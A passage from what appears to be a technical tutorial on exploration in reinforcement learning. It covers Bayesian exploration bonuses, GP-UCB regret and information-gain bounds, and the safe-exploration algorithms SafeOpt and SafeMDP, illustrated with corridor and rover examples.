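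A bonus that shrinks gradually is less wasteful. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes the general scheme, in which the agent plans with its average model plus a bonus, takes one step, updates its belief and plans again. In the Bayesian Exploration Bonus of Kolter and Ng (2009), the bonus is a constant divided by $n$, the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. They proved that this method approximates Bayes-optimal behaviour with high probability after a polynomial number of steps. Their proof requires a known reward function and a separate Dirichlet prior (a standard prior over probabilities) for the effects of each action in each state.

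The constant in the proof is $2H^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps the agent plans ahead (*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). For $H = 10$ the bonus is $200/n$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bonus exceeds the largest possible reward for the first 199 tries, so even this comparatively efficient method explores a great deal if the constant is used as written.

How fast the bonus should shrink depends on the goal. Kolter and Ng's $1/n$ bonus lets an agent perform nearly as well as a Bayes-optimal one, but a Bayes-optimal agent may give up on an action that looks bad under its prior, so this bonus is not always enough to find the best policy in the actual environment. Kolter and Ng also proved that for any bonus shrinking faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, there is an MDP in which the agent, with probability above 0.15, keeps falling short of the optimum by a fixed amount. This happens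 because the error of an average of $n$ noisy readings shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a faster-shrinking bonus eventually becomes too small to offset unluckily low early readings.

The posterior standard deviation of a GP shrinks at the slower rate. After $n$ readings of one state with prior variance 1, it equals $\sqrt{\lambda/(n+\lambda)}$, where $\lambda$ is the model's noise variance, so it is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for large $n$. It also falls when the agent reads nearby states, whereas a visit count changes only when the agent visits the state itself.

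### The GP-UCB rule

GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound) is the bandit algorithm that Srinivas and colleagues analysed. In each round it picks the state with the highest optimistic estimate:

$$s_t = \arg\max_s \left[\, \mu_{t-1}(s) + \alpha_t\, \sigma_{t-1}(s) \,\right].$$

The multiplier $\alpha_t$ comes from the confidence bound of the previous section, applied to reward. The agent would tend to get stuck on a minor peak if it followed only the mean, and it would map the whole function, including clearly poor regions, if it followed only the bonus.

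Suppose an agent is choosing between two unrelated options, A and B. It has tried A often and estimates its reward at 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. It estimates B's reward at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8. With a multiplier of 2 on the standard deviation, A scores 1.2 and B scores 2.1, so the agent tries B, using a sensor whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the reading is 0.3, B's estimate drops to 0.30 and its standard deviation to 0.10, so it scores 0.50 and the agent returns to A. If the reading is 1.4, B scores 1.58 and the agent stays with it. Compared with choosing A, the agent loses about 0.7 once if the result is bad and gains about 0.4 in every later round if it is good.

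If the multiplier is below 0.62, the agent may never try B, because A's score approaches 1.0 as the uncertainty about A shrinks, and B's score stays below that. GP-UCB also doesn't account for how many rounds remain. It still tries B in the final round, which lowers the expected reward by 0.5 when there are no later rounds in which to use what the agent learns. A planner that included its belief in the state would choose A instead.

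In an MDP the agent can't jump to B, so it puts the optimistic reward into the ordinary Bellman equation and plans a route. Suppose the agent is at A and the cells between A and B have no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at A appears to be worth 12, and settling at B appears to be worth 21 on arrival, so the agent sets off if B is at most five steps away. The value of 21 counts the same bonus at every future step, although a single reading would remove most of it. This does little harm as long as the agent replans after each reading, but it can send the agent on long trips that a Bayes-optimal planner would skip.

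Srinivas and colleagues compared GP-UCB with rules that had no regret guarantees at the time, including expected improvement, which picks the point with the largest expected gain over the best found so far. They tested the rules on synthetic functions, temperatures from 46 sensors in a building, and traffic speeds from 357 highway sensors. On the temperature data, GP-UCB and expected improvement did about equally well and beat the other rules. On the synthetic and traffic data, a rule that picks the point most likely to improve on the best so far did just as well as those two, so GP-UCB's main advantage was its proven regret guarantee.

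### Cumulative and simple regret

Let $s^*$ be the best state. The cumulative regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\, r(s^*) - r(s_t) \,\right].$$

If cumulative regret $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$ (sublinearly), the average loss per round tends to zero. Simple regret is $r(s^*) - r(\hat{s}_T)$, where $\hat{s}_T$ is the state the agent recommends at the end. Cumulative regret is the natural measure when rewards collected during exploration matter, and simple regret when only the final choice does. The best state visited has a regret no larger than the average, $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$, so a bound on cumulative regret also limits how far that state's reward can be from the optimum. The agent never observes either regret because it does not know $r(s^*)$.

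### Why the regret stays small

Suppose that the error bars hold at every state and in every round, which has probability at least $1-\delta$. The optimistic estimate at $s^*$ is then at least $r(s^*)$, and the agent chose the state with the highest optimistic estimate, so

$$r(s^*) \le \mu_{t-1}(s^*) + \alpha_t\sigma_{t-1}(s^*) \le \mu_{t-1}(s_t) + \alpha_t\sigma_{t-1}(s_t).$$

The true reward at the chosen state is at least its pessimistic estimate, $\mu_{t-1}(s_t) - \alpha_t\sigma_{t-1}(s_t)$. Subtracting gives

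$$r(s^*) - r(s_t) \le 2\alpha_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(s_t).$$

The uncertainty at $s^*$ no longer appears in the bound, so the agent can lose a lot in a round only if it was very uncertain about the state it chose. In that case, it also learns a lot from the reading.

The multiplier never decreases, so the total regret is at most $2\alpha_T$ times the sum of the standard deviations. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a sum of variances:

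$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le 2\alpha_T \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_{t-1}(s_t) \le 2\alpha_T\sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_{t-1}^2(s_t)}.$$

It remains to show that the agent can't be very uncertain in every round. The reading in round $t$ contributes $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1+\sigma_{t-1}^2(s_t)/\lambda)$ to the information gain, and the contributions add up to at most $\Gamma_T$. If the prior variance is at most 1, the posterior variance is too. Since the logarithm is concave, for every variance $v$ between 0 and 1,

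$$v \le \frac{\ln(1+v/\lambda)}{\ln(1+1/\lambda)}.$$

Adding this up over all rounds bounds the sum of variances by $2\Gamma_T/\ln(1+1/\lambda)$. The result is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le \alpha_T\sqrt{\frac{8\,T\,\Gamma_T}{\ln(1+1/\lambda)}}.$$

In the earlier numerical example, with $B$, $R$ and $\lambda$ all equal to 1, $\Gamma = 5$ and a multiplier of 5.2, the regret bound after 100 rounds is about 400. But a function with norm at most 1 has values between $-1$ and 1, so regret cannot exceed 200 in 100 rounds. Even if $\Gamma$ stayed at 5, the bound would become informative only after about 400 rounds. The bound is mainly useful for showing how regret grows.

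How fast regret grows depends on which multiplier the agent uses. If the reward function is a draw from the GP, the multiplier grows only with the square root of a logarithm, and regret is of order $\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T}$ up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed function with norm at most $B$, the multiplier also grows with $\sqrt{\Gamma_T}$. Chowdhury and Gopalan therefore obtain a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}\,(B\sqrt{\Gamma_T} + \Gamma_T)$, which is sublinear only if $\Gamma_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

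### How fast information gain grows

Besides the squared exponential kernel, most of this literature uses the Matérn family, which has a smoothness parameter $\nu$. A larger $\nu$ gives smoother functions, and the squared exponential kernel is the limit as $\nu$ goes to infinity. At distance $\rho$, the kernel with prior variance 1 is $e^{-\rho/\ell}$ for $\nu = 1/2$ and $(1+\sqrt{3}\rho/\ell)\,e^{-\sqrt{3}\rho/\ell}$ for $\nu = 3/2$.

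The growth rate follows from a rough count. One can write the unknown function as a sum of fixed shapes, from broad to fine, each with a coefficient that has its own prior variance. The agent can learn something about a coefficient from about $T$ readings only if the coefficient's prior variance is above roughly $1/T$. For a Matérn kernel in $d$ dimensions, the variance of the $m$-th coefficient falls as $m^{-(2\nu+d)/d}$, so the agent can learn about roughly $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ coefficients. For the squared exponential kernel, the variances fall roughly exponentially in $m^{1/d}$, so the agent can learn about only roughly $(\ln T)^d$ coefficients, and each contributes at most about $\ln T$.

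Srinivas and colleagues proved that the information gain grows no faster than $(\ln T)^{d+1}$ for the squared exponential kernel and, up to a logarithmic factor, $T^{d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))}$ for Matérn kernels. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) improved the Matérn rate to $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ with a logarithmic factor. *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026) removed that factor and showed that the resulting rate is exact up to a constant. It showed the same for the squared exponential rate $(\ln T)^{d+1}/(\ln\ln T)^d$, which Shogo Iwazaki had already proved and which is slightly lower than that of Srinivas and colleagues.

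These rates determine whether the bound for a fixed function is sublinear, and therefore useful. For the squared exponential kernel it is sublinear in every dimension, because any power of $\ln T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. For a Matérn kernel, the exponent of $\Gamma_T$ must be below one half, which requires $d(d+1) < 2\nu$ with the older rate and $d < 2\nu$ with the sharper one. On a two-dimensional map, the sharper rate relaxes the requirement from $\nu > 3$ to $\nu > 1$, so the common choices $\nu = 3/2$ and $\nu = 5/2$ now satisfy it. In three dimensions, $\nu = 3/2$ still fails.

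A rover's map has finitely many cells. On $K$ cells with prior variance at most 1, as Ma and Scarlett (2026) show in *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T\gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, the information gain is at most $\frac{K}{2}\ln(1+T/(K\lambda))$ for any kernel, so regret is eventually sublinear. But this can take many rounds. For 400 cells, 1,000 rounds and $\lambda = 1$, the limit on the information gain is 251. With $B = R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the resulting regret bound is about 40,000, or 20 times the largest possible loss. A rover can't visit each cell many times, so it needs the smoothness that the kernel provides.

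### More smoothing gives sublinear regret

For several years, researchers did not know whether GP-UCB performs badly on rough functions or the proofs just gave loose bounds. Whitehouse and colleagues showed in 2023 that GP-UCB's regret is sublinear for every Matérn kernel with $\nu > 1/2$ if the agent chooses $\lambda$ to suit the kernel. Earlier analyses had treated $\lambda$ as a constant. Their proof also assumes that the fixed shapes in the kernel's expansion are uniformly bounded.

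A large $\lambda$ makes the agent treat its readings as noisier than they are, so it smooths them more heavily. This reduces the information gain, to roughly $(T/\lambda)^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, but pulls the estimates further towards zero. With their multiplier, the regret bound for large $\lambda$ is of order

$$\sqrt{T}\left(B\sqrt{\lambda\,\Gamma_T} + R\,\Gamma_T\right).$$

For fixed $B$ and $R$, the two terms balance when $\lambda$ and $\Gamma_T$ are of the same order. Solving $\lambda = (T/\lambda)^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ gives $\lambda = T^{d/(2\nu+2d)}$. The regret is then of order $T^{(\nu+2d)/(2\nu+2d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. This exponent is less than 1 in every dimension, so the average loss always tends to zero.

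### What no algorithm can beat

Lower bounds show how much room for improvement remains. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, hide a needle in a haystack. They consider functions that are nearly flat except for one bump of height $\varepsilon$, whose position the agent does not know. For a Matérn kernel, the norm bound forces the bump to be at least about $\varepsilon^{1/\nu}$ wide, which leaves about $\varepsilon^{-d/\nu}$ places to hide it. Telling a bump from flat ground takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ noisy readings at each place. An agent therefore needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(2+d/\nu)}$ readings in total to find the bump, and until then it loses about $\varepsilon$ in most rounds. Choosing $\varepsilon$ so that the search takes all $T$ rounds gives a cumulative regret of at least order

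$$T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}.$$

The same argument applies to simple regret, the error of the final recommendation. In two dimensions with $\nu = 5/2$, halving this error takes about seven times as many readings in the worst case, compared with four times as many to halve the error of an average at a single known point.

With the sharper bound on the information gain, this lower bound is exactly of order $\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T}$. More generally, Ma and Scarlett show that for every non-constant continuous kernel on a closed and bounded domain, worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T/\ln T}$. The logarithm cannot be dropped in general, because on a small finite set $\Gamma_T$ grows as $\ln T$ while the best achievable regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. More complicated algorithms come close to these limits, so $\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T}$ is a fair standard for GP-UCB.

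The table gives the exponent of $T$ in two dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Exponents of 1 or more carry no information.

| Result for a fixed function | $\nu = 3/2$ | $\nu = 5/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| GP-UCB, constant $\lambda$, older information gain | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| GP-UCB, constant $\lambda$, sharper information gain | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| GP-UCB, $\lambda$ growing with $T$ | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | 0.70 | 0.64 |

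At least part of the remaining gap is GP-UCB's own fault. Wang and Zhang (2023), in *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism*, prove a lower bound for this particular algorithm with Matérn kernels. If the error bars are valid with some room to spare, there are functions on which GP-UCB's regret is at least of order

$$T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}\,\left(\lambda_T\,\alpha_T^2\right)^{\nu/(2\nu+d)}.$$

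The additional factor arises because a large bonus makes the agent keep returning to places it should already have ruled out. In the settings of Whitehouse and colleagues, $\lambda_T\alpha_T^2$ grows as $T^{d/(2\nu+2d)}$. Substituting this gives an exponent of $(\nu+2d)/(2\nu+2d)$, the same as in their upper bound, so a better proof could improve their result only by logarithmic factors.

This kind of analysis can reach the optimal rate only if $\lambda_T\alpha_T^2$ grows no faster than a power of $\ln T$. That looks difficult, because Lattimore's result from the previous section shows that the dependence on information gain in the inequalities behind the multiplier cannot be improved in general.

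### Easier cases: typical functions and exact readings

In the worst case, a function's peak is as hard to find as the norm bound allows. A function drawn from a GP usually has a clear peak, and *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) uses this to show that GP-UCB does much better on such functions. The standard proof replaces the information the agent collects with $\Gamma_T$, the most it could collect. But an agent that settles near the peak keeps taking readings from nearly the same state. If all $T$ readings came from one state with prior variance 1, the information gain would be only $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1+T/\lambda)$, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 readings with $\lambda = 1$.

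Iwazaki's proof starts from the older regret bound, which implies that most choices are nearly optimal. Near a unique peak the reward falls off quadratically, so nearly optimal choices are also close to the peak. The relevant information gain is then the gain over a small, shrinking neighbourhood of the peak. For the squared exponential kernel, this reduces regret to order $\sqrt{T}\ln T$. For Matérn kernels it gives $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, provided that $\nu > 2$ and $2\nu + d \le \nu^2$. In two dimensions the second condition requires $\nu$ to be at least 2.73, so the popular choice of 5/2 does not satisfy it.

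The result assumes that the agent knows the GP and that the noise is Gaussian with known variance. It holds with high probability but doesn't bound expected regret, because nobody knows how quickly the hidden constants worsen as the allowed failure probability shrinks. Those constants depend on how much higher the best peak is than the others and how sharply it curves. GP-UCB does not need these constants as input, unlike an earlier algorithm with a similar guarantee. The argument does not improve the worst-case bound for a fixed function, where the peak can be so low that the agent has no reason to settle anywhere.

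Without noise, the multiplier can be $B$ in every round, and regret is at most $2B$ times the sum of the standard deviations. After $t$ well-spread readings in $d$ dimensions, the gaps between them are about $t^{-1/d}$ wide, and for a Matérn kernel the standard deviation inside a gap is about $t^{-\nu/d}$. Over $T$ rounds, the sum of these standard deviations stays bounded if $\nu > d$ and grows as $T^{(d-\nu)/d}$ if $\nu < d$. Iwazaki (2025), in *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret*, proves that essentially the same rates hold wherever the agent chooses to measure. Total regret therefore stays below a constant for Matérn kernels with $\nu > d$ and for the squared exponential kernel. At $\nu = d$ the bound is of order $(\ln T)^2$. These guarantees hold with certainty if the kernel and the bound $B$ are correct.

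Iwazaki and Takeno (2025), in *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits*, had already obtained nearly optimal noise-free regret with phased elimination. That algorithm works in batches, measuring the most uncertain remaining points and discarding any point whose optimistic estimate is below another point's pessimistic one. In Iwazaki's two-dimensional simulations, averaged over 3,000 runs, GP-UCB had lower regret than phased elimination, so the newer theory makes the guarantee for GP-UCB consistent with its performance in these simulations.

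Real sensors always have some noise, and the lower bound of Scarlett and colleagues eventually applies at any fixed noise level. A more precise sensor still lowers the bound, which is proportional to $\sigma^{2\nu/(2\nu+d)}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. In two dimensions with $\nu = 5/2$, reducing $\sigma$ by a factor of 100 lowers the bound by a factor of about 27.

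## How does the learner work out where it may safely go?

The upper confidence bonus sends the agent wherever reward might be high, which is dangerous when some states could wreck it. The agent therefore treats a state as safe only if the pessimistic estimate of that state's safety reaches the threshold. This rule can keep an agent at its starting point if it is applied to each state separately. In the corridor, with a threshold of 0 and a multiplier of 2, the pessimistic estimate for cell 1 is about $-0.08$ after the reading at cell 0. This is just below the threshold, so the agent may not move. SNO-MDP avoids this problem with methods from two earlier algorithms, SafeOpt and SafeMDP, which also assume a limit on how steeply safety can change.

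### Certifying a new option from an old one

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for bandit problems, where the learner can immediately try any option certified as safe. One application was spinal cord therapy, in which a therapist chooses stimulation patterns for implanted electrodes and a bad pattern is often painful. SafeOpt uses a single unknown function $g$ to measure both payoff and safety, so the learner looks for the option with the highest $g$ and must never try one with $g$ below the safety threshold $h$.

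SafeOpt assumes that $g$ is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant $L$, which means that

$$|g(s) - g(s')| \le L\, d(s,s')$$

for any two options at distance $d(s,s')$. Let $l_t(s)$ and $u_t(s)$ be the lower and upper confidence bounds. If $g(s')$ is at least $l_t(s')$, then $g(s)$ is at least $l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s')$. The pessimistic safe set, which contains the options that the learner has certified, therefore grows by the rule

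$$S_t = \{\, s : l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h \ \text{ for some } s' \in S_{t-1} \,\}.$$

Suppose $L = 0.5$ in the corridor, so safety can change by at most 0.5 per cell. The lower bound at cell 0 is 0.79. Cell 1 must have a safety value of at least $0.79 - 0.5 = 0.29$, so it passes. Cell 2 fails, since $0.79 - 1.0 = -0.21$. The agent moves to cell 1 and gets a reading of 0.7, which gives cell 1 a lower bound of 0.51. Cell 2 now just passes, since its safety value must be at least $0.51 - 0.5 \approx 0.01$.

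| Cell | Own lower bound after the reading at cell 0 | Bound through cell 0 | Own lower bound after the reading at cell 1 | Bound through cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.08$ | 0.29 | 0.51 | – |
| 2 | $-0.99$ | $-0.21$ | $-0.34$ | 0.01 |
| 3 | $-1.57$ | $-0.71$ | $-1.27$ | $-0.49$ |

On its own interval, cell 2 would still fail by a wide margin.

### How much the Lipschitz constant assumes

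The result in this example depends heavily on the Lipschitz constant, so it matters where the constant comes from. One way to get it is from the norm bound $B$. For a squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1, the norm bound implies a smoothness inequality that gives a Lipschitz constant of $B/\ell$, which is exactly 0.5 when $B = 1$ and the length-scale $\ell$ is 2. Deriving the constant this way requires no assumption beyond the norm bound, and the learner uses that bound more fully than it would through the interval alone.

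On the Bayesian reading, where the function is a draw from this GP, $L = 0.5$ is much too small. The function's slope at each point has a standard deviation of $1/\ell = 0.5$, so it is steeper than $L$ allows nearly a third of the time. Sui and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant for their synthetic tests from the gradients of several random draws, which would give a larger value here. If $L$ were 1, the bound at cell 1 would be $0.79 - 1 = -0.21$, and the agent would be stuck again.

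Setting $L$ too high slows or stops exploration, and setting it too low produces false certificates. If safety fell from 1.0 to $-0.1$ between cells 0 and 1, the rule with $L = 0.5$ would still certify cell 1, and the agent would enter it. Turchetta and colleagues carried the same assumption over to SafeMDP, and a conference reviewer of their paper doubted that anyone would know $L$ in a real problem. The reviewer added that $L$ is often infinite, for instance when a robot can hit an obstacle.

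A designer can avoid $L$ by certifying an option only when its own lower bound reaches $h$. Sui and colleagues note that this works in practice, and that combining the two tests makes SafeOpt less sensitive to the choice of $L$. The lower-bound test alone is harder to pass in the corridor. However often the agent measures cell 0, cell 1 keeps a standard deviation of about 0.47, so it passes only if the value at cell 0 is above about 1.07. If the true value is 1.0, the agent will almost certainly stay at cell 0 permanently. A longer length-scale or a finer grid would help, because neighbouring cells would be more strongly correlated.

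Later work has tended to treat the need for a Lipschitz constant $L$ as a drawback. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) calls this kind of regularity setting an additional critical hyperparameter, and proposes a method that uses the GP posterior directly to choose informative safe points. The kernel still limits how fast the function can change, so a designer who drops $L$ relies more on the kernel.

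### Where to take the next reading

SafeOpt has two reasons to measure a certified option: the reading might enlarge the safe set, or the option might be the best one in it. An option of the first kind is an expander. Formally, $s$ is an expander if some uncertified $s'$ satisfies

$$u_t(s) - L\,d(s,s') \ge h,$$

so that $s'$ would pass if $g(s)$ turned out to be as high as the upper bound allows. The candidate maximisers are the certified options whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set. SafeOpt measures whichever expander or candidate maximiser has the widest interval, $u_t(s) - l_t(s)$.

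*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) describes a way to find expanders without a Lipschitz constant. The learner imagines a reading at $s$ equal to the upper bound, adds it to the data and recomputes the safe set. If the set grows, $s$ is an expander.

After the two readings in the corridor, the safe set consists of cells 0, 1 and 2. Cells 0 and 1 can no longer help certify cell 3, because their upper bounds of 1.18 and 0.90 are too low for their distances from it. Cell 2 has an upper bound of 1.02, and $1.02 - 0.5$ is above 0, so it is an expander. It also has the widest interval, at 1.36, so SafeOpt measures it next.

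Sui and colleagues use a simpler rule, Safe-UCB, as a comparison. It applies GP-UCB only within the safe set, choosing the certified option with the highest upper bound. In the corridor, it would go back to cell 0, which has the highest upper bound at 1.18. As long as the readings there average 1.0 and the multiplier stays at 2, it would never try cell 2, because that cell's upper bound settles just below 1.00. A much better cell might lie beyond cell 2, but Safe-UCB doesn't take into account that trying a mediocre option could certify others as safe.

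This also happened in simulation, where Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions on a 50-by-50 grid and ran the algorithms on each one from 100 safe starting points for 100 rounds. SafeOpt had lower average regret than Safe-UCB, which sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it neglected low-reward options on the boundary of the safe set. Both were very unlikely to sample values below the threshold. Ordinary GP-UCB did so regularly, and its regret was negative because Sui and colleagues measured regret against the best option that a safe learner could reach.

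The tests on real data gave less reason to prefer SafeOpt to Safe-UCB. The first used a database of film ratings, with the mean rating as the safety threshold. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, GP-UCB's fourth suggestion was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. SafeOpt explored slightly more films than Safe-UCB, and both made unsafe suggestions very rarely. The second test used 351 recorded stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. GP-UCB again soon chose unsafe settings, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set and found similar average responses. So the safety in these tests came from the certification rule, and the choice of expanders mattered mainly when the learner had to try a poor option before it could reach a good one.

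Roboticists quickly took up the method. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2016 study by Berkenkamp and colleagues with introducing safe Bayesian optimisation to control and robotics. The learner can go straight from one certified setting to another when tuning a controller, just as it can when choosing a film.

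### Getting there and getting back

To reach a cell, a rover has to drive through the cells in between. Turchetta and colleagues extended SafeOpt to this case with SafeMDP, which explores a finite MDP with known, deterministic moves. It aims only to find as much safe ground as possible, not to collect reward, so it drops the candidate maximisers and keeps the expanders.

A cell can pass the safety test and still be a bad place to go. In a crater with steep walls and a flat floor, the drive down is safe, and so is every move across the floor, because the threshold in the Mars problem limits only climbing. But the rover can't climb back out. A reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues asked why an agent needs to be able to return if it is always in a safe state. One reason is that a rover in the crater would stay intact but could never explore the rest of the map. In other places, it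 might run out of safe actions altogether.

SafeMDP therefore keeps two sets. One is the pessimistic safe set $S_t$, and the other is the part of it that the agent may enter, $\hat{S}_t$. Two operators define this second set. For any set of states $X$, the reachability operator adds every state that the agent can get to in one move from $X$:

$$R^{\text{reach}}(X) = X \cup \{\, s : s = f(s',a) \ \text{ for some } s' \in X \text{ and some action } a \,\}.$$

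The returnability operator adds every state in $S$ from which one move leads into $X$:

$$R^{\text{ret}}(S, X) = X \cup \{\, s \in S : f(s,a) \in X \ \text{ for some action } a \,\}.$$

Because the route back may take several moves, the agent applies the returnability operator repeatedly, using each result as the new $X$, until it finds no more states. The final set, $\bar{R}^{\text{ret}}(S,X)$, contains every state with a route to $X$ that stays inside $S$ on the way. On a finite map, this takes at most as many rounds as there are states.

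The agent may enter a state that passes all three tests:

$$\hat{S}_t = S_t \cap R^{\text{reach}}(\hat{S}_{t-1}) \cap \bar{R}^{\text{ret}}(S_t, \hat{S}_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the rover has certified the crater floor as safe but has not certified any route back up to the rim. The cell just inside the rim is safe and one move away, but repeatedly applying the returnability operator never adds it, so the rover stays out. If later readings certify a gentle slope on the far side that leads back to known ground, the operator works backwards along that slope and across the floor to the cell inside the rim, which then counts as returnable. SafeMDP also certifies new states only from $\hat{S}_{t-1}$, so every certificate is based on a state the agent could visit to take more readings.

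Once the agent has computed the bounds, it needs no further statistics to work out where it may safely go. Moldovan and Abbeel's method must solve a large linear program at every step because it handles safety and recovery together. In SafeMDP, moves are deterministic and known, so an ordinary search on a map is enough to handle recovery.

### Keeping the route home

A route home is useful only if it stays certified as safe. A lower bound can fall when new data arrive, even if the model is correct. In the corridor, the reading of 0.7 at cell 1 lowers the recomputed bound at cell 0 from 0.791 to 0.788. If a cell's bound were closer to the safety threshold, a similarly small drop could remove that cell from the safe set while the agent was relying on it to get back.

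SafeOpt and SafeMDP prevent this by intersecting intervals. If $Q_t(s)$ is the interval from the latest posterior, the algorithm uses

$$C_t(s) = C_{t-1}(s) \cap Q_t(s).$$

For states in the seed, $C_0(s)$ is $[h,\infty)$, which records that they are safe, and for all other states it is the whole real line. Intersecting the intervals keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound computed so far, so cell 0 keeps its 0.791 and the safe set never shrinks. The intersection doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the confidence theorem already covers all the intervals at once.

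The drawback is that the agent never withdraws a certificate. Suppose a faulty reading gives cell 0 a lower bound of 0.79, and later readings put its value near 0.2. The agent keeps the old bound and goes on using it to certify cell 1. The intersection of the cell's intervals may then be empty, which proves that at least one interval was wrong. A designer could have the agent stop when this happens, though neither algorithm includes such a check.

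### Choosing a target

In each round, SafeMDP finds the expanders in $\hat{S}_t$ and picks the one with the widest interval. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm to plan the shortest route there through certified states only. Once it arrives, it takes a reading, updates the GP and recomputes all the sets. It stops when no expander is left, or when every expander's interval is at most $\varepsilon$ wide, an accuracy the designer chooses.

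Turchetta and colleagues confine the route to $\hat{S}_t$ in their text but to $S_t$ in their pseudocode. The proof supports the pseudocode. A route back may pass through certified cells that are still more than one move from the previous $\hat{S}$, so a path inside $\hat{S}_t$ might not exist yet.

Measuring the expander with the widest interval makes sense if readings are the scarce resource, but this rule ignores distance. If the two most uncertain expanders lie at opposite ends of the map, the rover may drive back and forth between them, as the reviewer who questioned the need to return also pointed out. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can lead to long trips, and they expect far more moves than measurements. For a rover with limited power, measuring a nearby expander with a slightly narrower interval could be better.

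### What the agent can hope to find

A cautious agent cannot guarantee that it will find every safe state. Suppose the true safety values of cells 0 to 3 are 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, so all four are safe. Even if the agent knew the first three values exactly, the Lipschitz rule would give a lower bound of only $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$ at cell 3. Another function with the same first three values and the same limit on steepness drops below 0 at cell 3. The agent cannot distinguish the two functions from readings at cells 0 to 2, so if it relies on the Lipschitz limit alone, it must stay out of cell 3. Four readings at cell 2 that average 0.4 would bring that cell's upper bound just below 0.5. Cell 2 would then no longer be an expander, and exploration would end.

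The realistic goal is therefore the region that the agent can reach from the seed by repeated certification. Noise shrinks this region a little, because the agent learns each value only to within some error $\varepsilon$. Turchetta and colleagues first define the states that the agent could certify from a set $X$ with that much error:

$$R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(X) = X \cup \{\, s : g(s') - \varepsilon - L\,d(s,s') \ge h \ \text{ for some } s' \in X \,\}.$$

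They keep those that also pass the reachability and returnability tests. Starting from the seed, they repeat the whole step until nothing changes, and the result is $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$. In the corridor, $\bar{R}_0(S_0)$ consists of cells 0, 1 and 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, only cells 0 and 1 remain, since $0.7 - 0.3 - 0.5$ is negative.

A high-reward area beyond a ravine may therefore stay permanently out of reach, even if it is safe. A different seed or a smaller valid $L$ could change that. With $L = 0.3$, the steepest slope among these four cells, the bound at cell 3 would be $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$, and the cell would pass. An agent that also uses its GP intervals or the norm bound may certify some states outside $\bar{R}_0(S_0)$, because these assumptions can rule out functions that the Lipschitz limit allows.

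### The theorem

SafeMDP's main theorem assumes that $g$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ and has a bounded RKHS norm, that the noise is bounded and has zero mean given the past, and that the seed is safe and connected. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the agent visits is then safe. After at most $t^*$ measurements, the agent has also found everything it could hope for at accuracy $\varepsilon$, and nothing that it should not have certified:

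$$\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0) \subseteq \hat{S}_t \subseteq \bar{R}_0(S_0) \quad \text{for some } t \le t^*.$$

The number $t^*$ is the smallest integer for which

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\Gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C\,|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}.$$

Here $\beta$ multiplies the standard deviation directly, $\sigma$ is the noise level, and $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|$ is the number of states in the region. (Turchetta and colleagues write $\beta_t$ for the square of the multiplier, as Srinivas and colleagues do.)

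The proof of safety is a short induction. If $s$ is a newly certified state, some certified $s'$ satisfies $h \le l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s')$. The confidence bound makes this at most $g(s') - L\,d(s,s')$, and the Lipschitz condition makes that at most $g(s)$. So $s$ is safe whenever the confidence bounds hold. The returnability test and the connected seed ensure that there is a safe route between any two states in $\hat{S}_t$.

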